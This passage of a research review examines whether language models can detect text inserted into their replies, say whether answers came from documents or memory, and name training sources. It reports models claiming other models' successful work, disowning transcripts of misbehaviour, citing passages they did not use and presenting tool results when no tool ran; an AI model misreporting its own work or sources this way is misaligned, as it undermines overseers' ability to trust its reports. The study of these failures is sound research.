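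In the opposite test, the researchers made the inserts more like the model's usual writing by giving each model five of its own ordinary replies to imitate when it wrote them. The share of inserts that Opus 4.5 flagged fell from about 35 to 6 per cent in reasoning, from 35 per cent to zero at the start of an answer, and from 9 per cent to zero in an earlier turn. These inserts still argued for the option that the model normally rejects.

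Some models that otherwise flagged almost nothing did flag inserts when the style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1 per cent of inserts written in capitals with many exclamation marks, but 96 per cent of those in the cute, lisping spelling used on some internet forums. Qwen3-coder flagged none of the 3,798 inserts in capitals. Wang and colleagues warn that such text may also lead a model to role-play, so these figures are not comparable with the main results.

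When Opus 4.5 could explain its answer, it most often said it flagged inserted reasoning because of the visible tag that opened it, which it rarely writes for casual questions. It mentioned the tag or another formatting oddity in 97 per cent of these cases. For the other two kinds of insert, its most common reason was that the text didn't sound like its own writing. But the model generated these explanations too, and they may not give the real cause. At least some of the genuine replies in the reasoning condition contained the same tag, and Opus claimed all of them as its own, so the tag alone can't have been enough to make it flag a reply.

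### Drifting back without flagging anything

Wang and colleagues also measured whether the model's final answer returned to its usual preference. Across the models, kinds of insert and directions of argument, this was almost unrelated to how well the models detected inserts (r = 0.08). The two also had different causes. Inserts that opposed a model's preference multiplied the odds of a return by between 6.5 and 32 across the eight models, while rephrasing the inserts had little consistent effect on those odds.

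The correlation compares average results and doesn't show what happens in individual replies. The published rates for Opus 4.5 with opposing reasoning inserts imply this breakdown:

| | Flagged as inserted | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returned to its usual answer | 24% | 25% |
| Kept to the inserted position | 11% | 40% |

Opus flagged about half the inserts it drifted away from, but only about a fifth of those it went along with. So flagging and drifting away are related in this case, although each often occurs without the other.

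A model can therefore abandon a position that someone else wrote into its reply without recognising that someone else wrote it, because its usual preference leads it back either way. In one reply, someone else had written that Opus preferred a manicured lawn to a wildflower garden. Opus switched to the garden but treated the lawn answer as its own, explaining that it had leaned towards what people conventionally value.

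This happened even more on questions about ethics and the model's own values. Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer after 87 per cent of inserts containing opposing reasoning, compared with 49 per cent on everyday questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting these inserts fell to 53 per cent. In one case, the inserted text said that it was wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus rejected this but wrongly accepted the mistake as its own, saying that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

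This ability affects any test that inserts text into a model's reply, including many tests with planted errors, because the model may respond differently to words it doesn't recognise as its own.

### Claiming successes and disowning everything

Longer transcripts gave less consistent results. Wang and colleagues had six models work on 50 real software problems and hold ordinary conversations with a simulated user. They then showed models these transcripts as their own past turns and asked who had written them. The table gives balanced accuracy on the programming transcripts for four wordings of the question.

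| Wording of the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard question | 80.0% | 54.3% | 71.0% | 41.0% | 56.9% |
| Insertion not mentioned | 53.7% | 52.7% | 77.3% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| Asked to reason | 52.2% | 78.0% | 81.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| Insertion explained | 76.7% | 86.3% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.2% |

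The ranking of the models depends on the wording of the question and on the material. On ordinary chats, with the standard question, GPT-5.2 scored 74 per cent and Opus 4.5 scored 52 per cent.

GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim programming work that had succeeded than work that had failed. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process." A model that tends to claim successes and disown failures could look good at recognising its own work if it succeeded more often than the other models, and could score below chance if it succeeded less often. To rule this out, researchers would need to test recognition separately on successful and failed work.

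Opus 4.6 labeled almost all the programming transcripts as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written. Its scores with the last two wordings show that it could tell many of its own transcripts from the others, but a strong bias toward one answer partly hid this ability, as it did for GPT-4 with the single summaries.

Hidden formatting also revealed some inserts. When the testing software reloaded GPT-5.2's saved messages, it sometimes added a tag containing an encoded identification number. The model could see this tag, but people reading the transcript in the software's viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing the tags changed Opus's answers by about 24 percentage points on ordinary chats, and by much less, in the opposite direction, on programming. Its correct answers on tagged chats had therefore depended partly on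 reading a label the experimenters left in by accident.

Opus 4.5 also denied writing 88 per cent of a set of transcripts in which an agent had seriously misbehaved. Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of such misbehaviour that Opus had written, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly deny writing its own. It may deny writing any transcript that shows bad behaviour, whoever wrote it.

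### Spotting a change of writer

To compare models on identical material, Wang and colleagues took 198 existing conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. They asked 14 models how likely it was that the turn came from a different source than the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80 (d' = 1.20). GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. Three older OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate the replaced turns as less suspicious than the originals. The results barely depended on which model had written the replacement.

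The models under test hadn't written the original turns either, so the task is closer to external source monitoring than to recognising one's own words. A model can do well by noticing that a formal list with headings doesn't match the short, casual replies around it.

When researchers asked the models to continue these conversations, fewer than 1 per cent of the replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation, about someone who denied the Holocaust, the replaced turn discussed a software tool called LangChain. When asked, Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance that this turn was inserted at 100 per cent, but when told to continue, it ignored the turn and returned to the original subject. A model's failure to mention an inserted turn is therefore poor evidence that it can't detect one.

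### Adding the thought before the word

All these experiments changed the inserted text or the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) kept the text the same and changed the model's internal state before the insert. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

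He then repeated the test with exactly the same words, but added the matching concept to the model's activations as it read the sentence. He did this using a direction in the activations that he had found by recording the model when it was about to talk about that concept. With "bread" added, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why it had come to mind. It then found this reason bizarre and backed away from it, but in another case it defended its invented reason with confidence.

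Lindsey ran this on 50 pairs of sentences and words and counted how often the model called the word an accident. Adding the matching concept reduced that rate, but only at the right strength and in layers slightly past the middle of the model. Adding an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't just confused by the interference. Adding the matching concept after the word, while the model read the question about it, didn't reduce the rate either, so the concept had to be there before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in most of the others.

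This is good evidence that the model's judgment draws on its earlier processing, since the text itself never changed. It is less clear whether that processing amounts to an intention to say "bread". The added concept might have made the model process the sentence as if it were about bread, so that "bread" would seem a natural reply when the model reread it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, so the concept hadn't overwritten the text, but it could still have changed how the model interpreted the sentence. He describes a range of possibilities, from working out afresh what the model would have said to looking up a stored prediction of the reply. His experiment rules out only the extreme case in which the model uses nothing but the raw text.

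The experiment also tested only inserted words, so it doesn't show how often the models would disown a word they had chosen themselves. Without that rate, d' can't be calculated for this task.

### Swapping the cache

*From Simulation to Enaction*, a May 2026 paper by Asvin G. and Lindsey, looks for the same kind of record in an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. They first showed that the model settles on a topic before it writes anything. When asked 50 times to think of a food and say why it was interesting, the model chose from far fewer foods than the version without chat training did. When they started its answer with a different topic, such as "Haggis is", it remained less certain about each next word for the rest of the answer.

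They then told the model that there was a 50 per cent chance that someone had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer the question, examine its answer for signs that someone had done so, and give a verdict. While it did this, the researchers altered the cache for the user's message, replacing the keys and values for "Think of a food" with those from a separate run in which the user had asked the model to describe haggis. They did this in two situations.

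In one case, the model had chosen its own topic and, without the swap, would correctly have said that nothing was prefilled. After the swap, the cache indicated haggis but the answer was about something else, and the model wrongly reported a prefill. The researchers could produce this error in all eight subjects they tried, including sports, inventions and philosophers.

In the other, they had prefilled "Haggis is" and the model would have detected it. After the swap, the cache matched the prefill. They tested five subjects on which the model reliably detected the prefill and gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The swap reduced that probability to below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth.

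The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just as the model began to examine the answer. This left the cached results for the answer unchanged, so the model must have compared its answer with something stored at the user's message, and done so only when it had to judge the answer.

The researchers interpret what is stored there as the model's intended topic. But the cache for the user's message also contains the user's request, so the swap in effect gave the model a different question. If someone has asked about haggis, an answer about haggis looks natural and one about pizza looks odd, whether or not the model has stored a plan. The result would look the same if the model only checked its answer against the request. A better test would alter the part of the cache that holds the planned topic and leave the request unchanged. Lindsey's method of adding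 concepts comes closer to that, though it was used on different models.

The cache experiment does seem to rule out another explanation, that the model flags a prefill because it assigned the words a low probability. Llama has internal directions that track how improbable each new word was. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap that lay along these and related directions, the verdict stayed the same. Applying only the rest reproduced the full effect. Improbable words do affect how certain the model is about its next words, so its response to unexpected text can be separate from its report on that text. Gemma's verdicts on its wrong trivia answers were likewise only weakly related to the probability it had assigned to its own words.

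Llama's explanations don't match what the swap revealed. In one transcript, it correctly reported a prefill in an answer about the colour blue, explaining that the first sentence was a little more poetic than its usual style. The instructions had told it to look for unusual phrasing, which may be why it gave that reason.

### Style on the page, or a record of what came before

The results with Opus 4.5 favour the explanation that the model judges inserts by their style. If it checked a record of its intended answer when asked about an insert, it should flag one that argued for the wrong option, however well the insert imitated its voice. But imitation almost eliminated the flags, and rephrasing the same argument in another model's voice increased them.

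Style can't explain Lindsey's results, because the model's verdict changed while the text stayed the same. A single word such as "bread", as in his test, also has hardly any style. It seems odd because it doesn't follow from what came before. An argument for blockbuster games, by contrast, is a reasonable answer to a question about games, so its voice may be the most noticeable thing wrong with it. Models may use whichever sign of a mismatch is strongest in a particular test, which would make the two sets of results compatible.

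The evidence for the two accounts also comes from different models. Wang and colleagues could observe only the output of Opus 4.5, so they couldn't check whether a record of its preferred answer existed inside the model and went unused. Someone with access to a model's activations could combine the two experiments by inserting answers that imitate the model's style and adding the concept of the inserted answer to its activations while it reads the question. If the model flagged the inserted answers only when the concept hadn't been added, style couldn't explain the difference.

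## Can a model say whether an answer came from a document or from what it already knew?

A model writes every word of its answer even when the information comes from a document, so knowing that the model wrote the words doesn't tell us where the information came from. Suppose a model reads a document that says the capital of France is Paris, then answers "Paris". The document supports the answer, but the model would probably have said "Paris" anyway, so we can't tell whether it used the document. If the document falsely says the capital is Tokyo, we can tell, because "Tokyo" must have come from the document and "Paris" from the model's parametric knowledge. If the document says only that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, neither answer can have come from it.

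*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) applies this distinction to citations. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the answer, and faithful only if the answer also depended on that document. If a model answers from what it already knew and then cites a document that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

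A source report is a model's reply when someone asks where its answer came from. To be true, it must describe what the model used to produce the answer, as a faithful citation must. Checking whether the document supports the answer can't show what the model used.

### What a source report depends on

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how models produce reports of where their answers came from. They tested four open models, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, on up to 155 simple facts about subjects such as capitals, chemical symbols and authors. None of the models ran in a reasoning mode. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to say whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from what it knew ("knowledge"). Its instructions were to use a relevant document even if it conflicted with its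 knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge.

| Document | Answer | Usual source report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

A model could produce these reports by rereading the document to look for its answer. It could instead compare the answer with what it knows, and attribute "Tokyo" to the document because it knows that Tokyo is wrong. Or it could read a trace left in the cache when it produced the answer. To distinguish these explanations, Afendulev and colleagues let the model answer normally, changed part of the cache, and only then asked where the answer had come from.

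The researchers first tested whether the model reread the document when reporting its source. After the model had answered "Tokyo" from the document, they either deleted the document's keys and values or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document, leaving the cache for the question and answer unchanged. If the model reread the document, it would no longer find "Tokyo" there and should switch its report to "knowledge". No report changed in any of the four models, although the models could quote the replacement document when asked. Similarly, when a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that said "Paris" never made it report "context".

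Next, they transplanted the cache of the question and answer from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient). Both runs had the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but the donor had the supporting document and the recipient had an irrelevant one. All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the question and answer occupied the same positions in both runs. The transplant didn't change any of the recipient's words, and the recipient kept its own document. Yet its report always changed to the donor's, in both directions and in all four models. Transplants between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing.

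This also counts against the idea that models only judge the answer against what they know, since the answer was "Paris" throughout. In another version of the test, the researchers took runs in which the model had read and repeated that the capital was Tokyo, and replaced only the question's cache with one from a run with a neutral document. Qwen3 8B then attributed every false answer to its own knowledge, and OLMo 7B did so 90 per cent of the time. The larger models did so less often, at 68 per cent for OLMo and 26 per cent for Qwen.

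Swapping the cache in the haggis experiment on Llama 3.1 70B had a similar effect on reports of prefills, but the researchers took that cache from a different request. In this experiment, the question's words were identical in both runs, so the difference must come from how the model had processed them.

### Changing the trace directly

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cache responsible. Working with the two smaller models, they compared runs that had a supporting document with runs that had an irrelevant one. At each layer, they averaged the value vectors over the tokens of the question, and separately over those of the answer, and calculated the mean difference:

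d = mean(V_supporting − V_irrelevant).

After the model had answered a new question, they shifted its values along this direction before asking for the source:

V′ = V ± αd.

Adding d should push the report towards "context", and subtracting it should push it towards "knowledge". α sets the strength, where 1 is the average difference between the two kinds of run. The researchers calculated d from some kinds of fact and tested it on others, so d couldn't simply encode particular answers.

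With α set to 3, the shift reversed 98.9 to 100 per cent of reports, whichever kind of document the model had read. Random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. After shifts strong enough to reverse every report in the two main conditions, the models could still repeat their answers and quote the document. But with α set to 1, the shift reversed only 0 to 43 per cent of reports, depending on the model and document, so reversing nearly all of them required an exaggerated shift.

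A further experiment avoided the exaggeration by using keys as well as values. The researchers copied only the component of the donor's cache that lay along the fitted directions, at its natural size. The recipient's report then matched the donor's in 97.9 per cent of cases for OLMo and in all cases for Qwen. When they copied the donor's whole question-and-answer cache but left that component as it was in the recipient, only 1.1 per cent of OLMo's reports changed and none of Qwen's. That component therefore accounts for nearly all of the transplant's effect in these pairs.

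### A record of use, or of a relevant document?

Afendulev and colleagues compared runs in which a relevant document was available, and the model presumably used it, with runs in which there was nothing relevant to use. The trace could therefore reflect either the document's availability or the model's use of it.

Some of the detailed results favour availability. In three of the four models, transplanting the question's cache alone changed at least 75 per cent of the reports, while transplanting the answer's cache alone changed at most 3 per cent. Most of the trace is therefore in place before the first word of the answer appears, though the model chooses that word while processing the token just before it. The question's cache also seems to contain a kind of summary of the document. When Qwen3 8B received this cache from a run with an irrelevant document, it wrongly reported in 77 per cent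 of cases that its own document didn't mention the subject.

Other results link the trace to the model's use of the document. When the researchers shifted the values while the model was answering, instead of afterwards, the answer itself often changed. With a document that said "Tokyo" and instructions to follow it, subtracting d made OLMo give the true answer in 71 per cent of cases and Qwen in 51 per cent. With the opposite instructions, adding d made them give the document's answer in 85 and 73 per cent of cases. Random shifts rarely had these effects, although they moved 24 per cent of OLMo's answers towards the document. The trace could instead record whether a relevant document was available, because a model that processed the question as if it had none would also answer from memory.

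To better isolate the model's use of the document, the researchers kept the same false document and changed only the instruction about whether to trust it. Applying the resulting direction to the answer's values removed between 31 and 100 per cent of "context" reports, but adding it in Qwen created hardly any such reports. The two instructions had also produced different answers, so the direction may partly encode what the model said, a question Afendulev and colleagues leave open.

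The results also don't establish how accurate source reports are. The researchers kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected for the document, which was usually 92 to 100 per cent. The main exception was OLMo 7B with irrelevant facts, where they kept 81 to 82 per cent and most of the rest were refusals. Unedited models therefore usually gave the expected report, but that report isn't always known to be true. A model that read "Paris" and answered "Paris" was expected to say "context", and the researchers didn't check whether it had relied on the document or its memory. The rates near 100 per cent measure how reliably the edits change a report.

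The conversations were also under 300 tokens long and used one wording of the source question. When Wikipedia paragraphs replaced single sentences, 97.2 to 100 per cent of reports followed the transplanted cache, and changing the document altered at most 1.6 per cent of reports.

### Leaving only one possible source

To measure accuracy, researchers need answers whose source they know. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, produced such answers by leaving the model only one possible source. Their procedure, AttriWiki, picks a name from a Wikipedia passage. It then prompts the model in three ways, without the passage, to see whether the model can recall the name.

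If the model recalls the name, AttriWiki removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to answer from memory. If the model never recalls it, AttriWiki leaves the name in the passage and removes a different one, so that a missing name doesn't reveal the source. Both versions end with an unfinished sentence such as "The town is called", which the model completes. Brink and colleagues collected about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

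Researchers trained probes on the models' activations to distinguish answers recalled from memory from answers read in the passage. The best probes reached an F1, averaged over the two sources, of 0.95 to 0.96 at the last token of the name and 0.92 to 0.93 at the first token the model wrote. Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the passages contained some clues to the source, but not enough to explain the probes' accuracy.

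Without retraining, a simpler probe was 92 to 99 per cent accurate on two existing sets of questions. One set included passages containing the answers and the other had no passages, so the probe could have done well just by detecting whether the answer was in the text. AttriWiki has the same weakness, because the name is in the passage exactly when the model has to read it there.

Brink and colleagues ran several checks on this. When they paired known facts with irrelevant passages, the probe still attributed 92 per cent of the answers to memory. When the irrelevant passage contained the answer's exact words, the probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe scored 0.54, which is close to guessing. So matching words cause some of the probes' errors. The most informative check used false statements that contradicted facts the model had learned, as in the Tokyo example, so the answer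 showed which source the model had used. On this check, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts but well below its results on AttriWiki.

The model made more mistakes when it used the wrong source. When it needed its own knowledge but the probe indicated that it had followed the irrelevant passage, its error rate was up to about 70 per cent higher. When it needed the passage but relied on memory, the error rate was about 30 per cent higher. These increases are relative, so if 20 per cent of the other answers were wrong, a 70 per cent increase would bring the error rate to 34 per cent. Using the wrong source may not have caused the mistakes, because a confusing question could lead to both. Many answers were wrong even when the model had used the right source.

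The probes show that a model's activations carry information about where an answer came from. Brink and colleagues didn't ask the models to report the source, so they didn't test whether the models could put that information into words.

### Removing passages

Other methods try to identify the source from outside the model, by removing parts of the document and measuring how the response changes. They work well when the document is the only source of the information. But if a model already knows the capital of France, removing the sentence that names Paris will hardly affect its answer, so that sentence will get almost the same score as an irrelevant one.

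In July 2026, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested four such methods on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They trained the models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, so that the researchers knew what had gone into the weights. For each of 1,987 questions, they combined three passages from those documents with three the models had not been trained on. The methods had to sort the passages into the two groups. The best result was 52 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

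The methods were designed to score how much each passage contributes, and Trinh and colleagues added the rules that divided these scores into two groups. Their labels record whether the model had seen a passage in training. A model can have seen a passage and still read the answer from the copy in front of it, so the labels may account for some of the failure. The further training may also store knowledge differently from a model's original training. Even so, the result shows that a low score from these methods can't be taken as evidence that the model answered from memory.

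### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models use the passages they cite. If a model answered that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and cited one of several passages containing that date, the researchers would change the date to a false one in all the passages and ask again. A model that then gave the false date had used the passages, while one that still said 1869 had answered from memory. At first they edited only the body of each passage, which sometimes left the original answer visible in a title. When they removed it from the titles too, the share of answers that seemed to come from memory fell by roughly half.

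| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, answers with a citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited passages for 89 to 100 per cent of the answers they had given from memory, about as often as for answers they had read. None of the passages cited for answers from memory contained the value in the answer, because the edit had removed it. An automatic checker that tests whether a passage supports a claim still couldn't distinguish remembered answers from read ones, seemingly because it failed to detect the wrong numbers. Abbas and colleagues argue that such checks must fail because models pick citations that agree with their answers. That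 may often be true, but none of the passages cited for remembered answers agreed with them here.

The rates depend on how believable the false value is. Qwen 7B answered from memory 4.6 per cent of the time when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3 per cent of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. The edit can therefore affect which source the model uses, and a model that rejects a date of 1729 for the canal may have relied on the passage when the passage gave the right date.

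In about a quarter of its replies, Qwen 14B gave the passage's value, added the one it recalled, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. These replies accurately separated the passage's information from the model's own, which the researchers hadn't planned for and nobody had asked the model to do. The other models did this in fewer than 1 per cent of replies.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether the models' output probabilities revealed an answer's source. With the passages present, the probability of the disputed value carried almost no information about its source. Comparing the model's probabilities with and without the passages worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.79, but mostly because it showed what the model already knew. Qwen 7B could produce 220 of the values without the passages, but it followed the edited passages on 191 of those.

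The source a model follows also varies with the model family and with who seems to be making the claim. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) estimated how much models' own knowledge, documents and users each influenced whether the models answered correctly. Models' own knowledge accounted for 44.3 per cent of the influence on average, but the family average was 37.7 per cent for Llama and 77.1 per cent for GPT-4o. Models generally gave documents more weight than users.

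A model can also be influenced by a source that its answer doesn't follow. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) gave three open models a prompt that named a footballer's old club and a current Wikipedia page that named his new one. When Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b wrongly answered with the old club, the new club had often ranked above it partway through the upper layers and fallen behind only near the end. A source report limited to "context" or "knowledge" can't describe such a case well.

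### Citations from models that search

Users mostly encounter source reports as citations. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) showed that adding a few words to a passage can change which passage a model cites. Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it hadn't cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

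This happened to 9 to 15 per cent of the claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3 per cent on a set based on other web text. Matching words can therefore lead a model to cite a source even when a better one is available, though this doesn't show that the original citations were wrong. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct final answers, and these did no better.

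Walters and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search, on facts that had changed since its training. In 53.6 per cent of the cases where it searched, it answered from the short extracts in the search results without opening a page. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, opened no pages, and answered yes, citing the company's site, although Chriss's successor had taken over in March.

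Only 2.6 per cent of Luna's answers cited a page that contradicted them. In tests that gave Luna and several open models the same search results, the share ranged from 1.0 to 9.4 per cent. When a question asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations for outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 for current answers. An answer probably didn't come from a page that contradicts it, but it may not have come from a page that agrees with it either. Larger audits have the same limit, because comparing a claim with a page can't show whether the model used the page. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), for example, collected 761,495 pairs of claim and cited source to check from ten search models made by five companies.

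A model can also report a source that never existed. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models had given wrong answers, and counted how often the models presented a tool's result when no tool had run. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5 per cent for a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The testing software was partly responsible, because models often wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer without running the tool.

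None of these studies asked a leading model whether it had used a document and then checked the reply by changing the document. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) comes closest, but it concerns suggestions from users. When a suggestion changed a frontier model's answer, the model usually didn't disclose the influence. The researchers also trained a model to acknowledge such influence in its reasoning. This model's balanced accuracy at saying whether the suggestion had mattered was 74 per cent in its reasoning, but 50 per cent, the same as guessing, in the final answers that a user would read.

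## Can a model say where in its training it learned something?

A model can correctly report that it answered from its own knowledge without identifying where that knowledge came from. If a user asks how it knows that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, it may name an encyclopaedia or a history of Egypt. That answer is true only if the model was trained on that text and learned the date from it.

Ordinary training gives a model little basis for saying where it learned something. Developers shuffle a very large collection of documents and train the model only to predict the next word. A model that correctly predicts "1869" does equally well whichever document taught it the date, so training doesn't reward it for linking the date to that document. A well-known date also appears in thousands of documents. If each of them strengthened the model's knowledge a little, no single document is the source.

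*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) compares this to source amnesia in people. In its example, Llama 2 7B responded to a request for a source by naming and summarising an article that doesn't exist. But a person with source amnesia did read or hear the information, and may once have remembered doing so. Ordinary training may never give a model a memory of encountering the information.

The comparison also fails for texts that name their source. A model can say that "To be, or not to be" comes from *Hamlet* because many documents print the line together with the title. It has learned the source as a fact about the line, and may have no information about which of those documents it learned the line from.

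### Training a model to name its documents

Developers can deliberately include sources in the training text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, did this with TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people and put each fact in only one document, so that it had a single true source. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of each surname in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

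They continued training TinyLlama on these documents with the identifiers inserted. They then used half of the documents to teach it to answer questions and add the identifier of the document behind each answer. The test questions came from the other half.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model learned the facts but was poor at naming the documents they came from. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole rather than to individual facts. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model's first choice was the right document for 47.3 per cent of the questions it answered correctly. The software let the model write only identifiers that existed.

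A surname in the question reveals part of the identifier, so the model could have guessed some of these correctly. But when the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, it still chose correctly 39.8 per cent of the time, so it must have learned which facts went with which number.

Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80 per cent longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. In a version that added less text, the identifier appeared once at the end, and the model learned to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, which makes every answer longer. The model also had to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

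In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied self-correction) tried this on more realistic documents. They continued training Qwen 2.5 7B on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of fictional documents. In the simple version, each passage ended with its document's title. The other version added practice questions written by other models. Some gave a title and asked about the document's contents, while others required an answer citing the titles of several documents.

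The table shows the share of citations that were right. For Wikipedia, a citation counted as right if the cited article supported the claim. For the other two, it had to name the particular document behind the question.

| Questions based on | Qwen, no further training on the documents | Qwen, titles appended | Qwen, practice questions | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
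| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | – |

The fictional documents are the best test, because Qwen couldn't have learned their contents anywhere else. For these documents, appending titles hardly helped, but with the practice questions about a quarter of the citations were right. The practice material for the whole collection was seven times as long as the documents.

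GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about the scientific papers but never cited the right paper. The comparison with Qwen is a little unfair, since the software restricted Qwen to real titles and couldn't do the same for GPT-4.1. Both GPT-4.1 and Qwen without the practice questions were much better at citing the right Wikipedia article, whose title is often the name of the thing the question is about.

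Guessing titles doesn't explain all of Qwen's success. A version trained only on the fictional documents got 55.9 per cent of its citations right when the true title closely resembled the question and answer, and still got 40.0 per cent right when hundreds of other titles resembled them more.

A model that can identify a document from its text may still be unable to identify it as the source of a fact. After repeated training on the fictional documents with appended titles, Qwen gave the correct title for 74.6 per cent of them when shown the full text, but for only 6.0 per cent when shown a question and its own answer. With practice questions, these figures rose to 95.2 and 54.2 per cent.

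In both studies, the training text stated the source next to the facts. The results show that models can be trained, with considerable effort, to learn such labels, but not that they can say where they learned something without them.

### Traces of when a model learned something

Training may also leave unintended traces. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for traces of the order in which a model learned things. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string so that Llama 3.2 1B couldn't recognise anyone. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on facts about six groups of these people, one after another.

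Probes trained on the model's activations could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, even for people the probes hadn't trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart.

To test whether a model could report this information, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned one on two groups of strings, one after the other, then trained it to identify which stage some of the strings came from. It identified the correct stage for 79.8 per cent of the remaining strings, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model can use the trace after training on labelled examples, but the researchers leave open whether a model could do so without such training.

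It is less clear what the trace records. When the researchers retrained the model on an earlier group, that group then looked like the most recent one, so the trace doesn't mark when the model was first trained on a group. Training longer on a group also made it look more recent. But after 30 more rounds of training on all the groups mixed together, probes could still separate the first group from the last about 63 per cent of the time, even though both had by then appeared equally recently in training. Differences in the model's confidence didn't fully explain the effect.

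The trace is also much weaker for individual texts. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage a question came from only about 60 per cent of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training. A model would need information at least this specific to name the document where it learned a fact.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) studies whether fine-tuned models can describe what they learned, including models that had picked up broadly harmful behaviour from narrow training examples. These models' reports mostly described the general behaviour, not the examples. Even when the models described the behaviour correctly, they often invented a condition for it, such as the user greeting the model in Spanish. The method for obtaining the reports required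 the training data, so the results don't show what a model would say unaided. The study also didn't ask the models which examples had taught them the behaviour.

### Invented references

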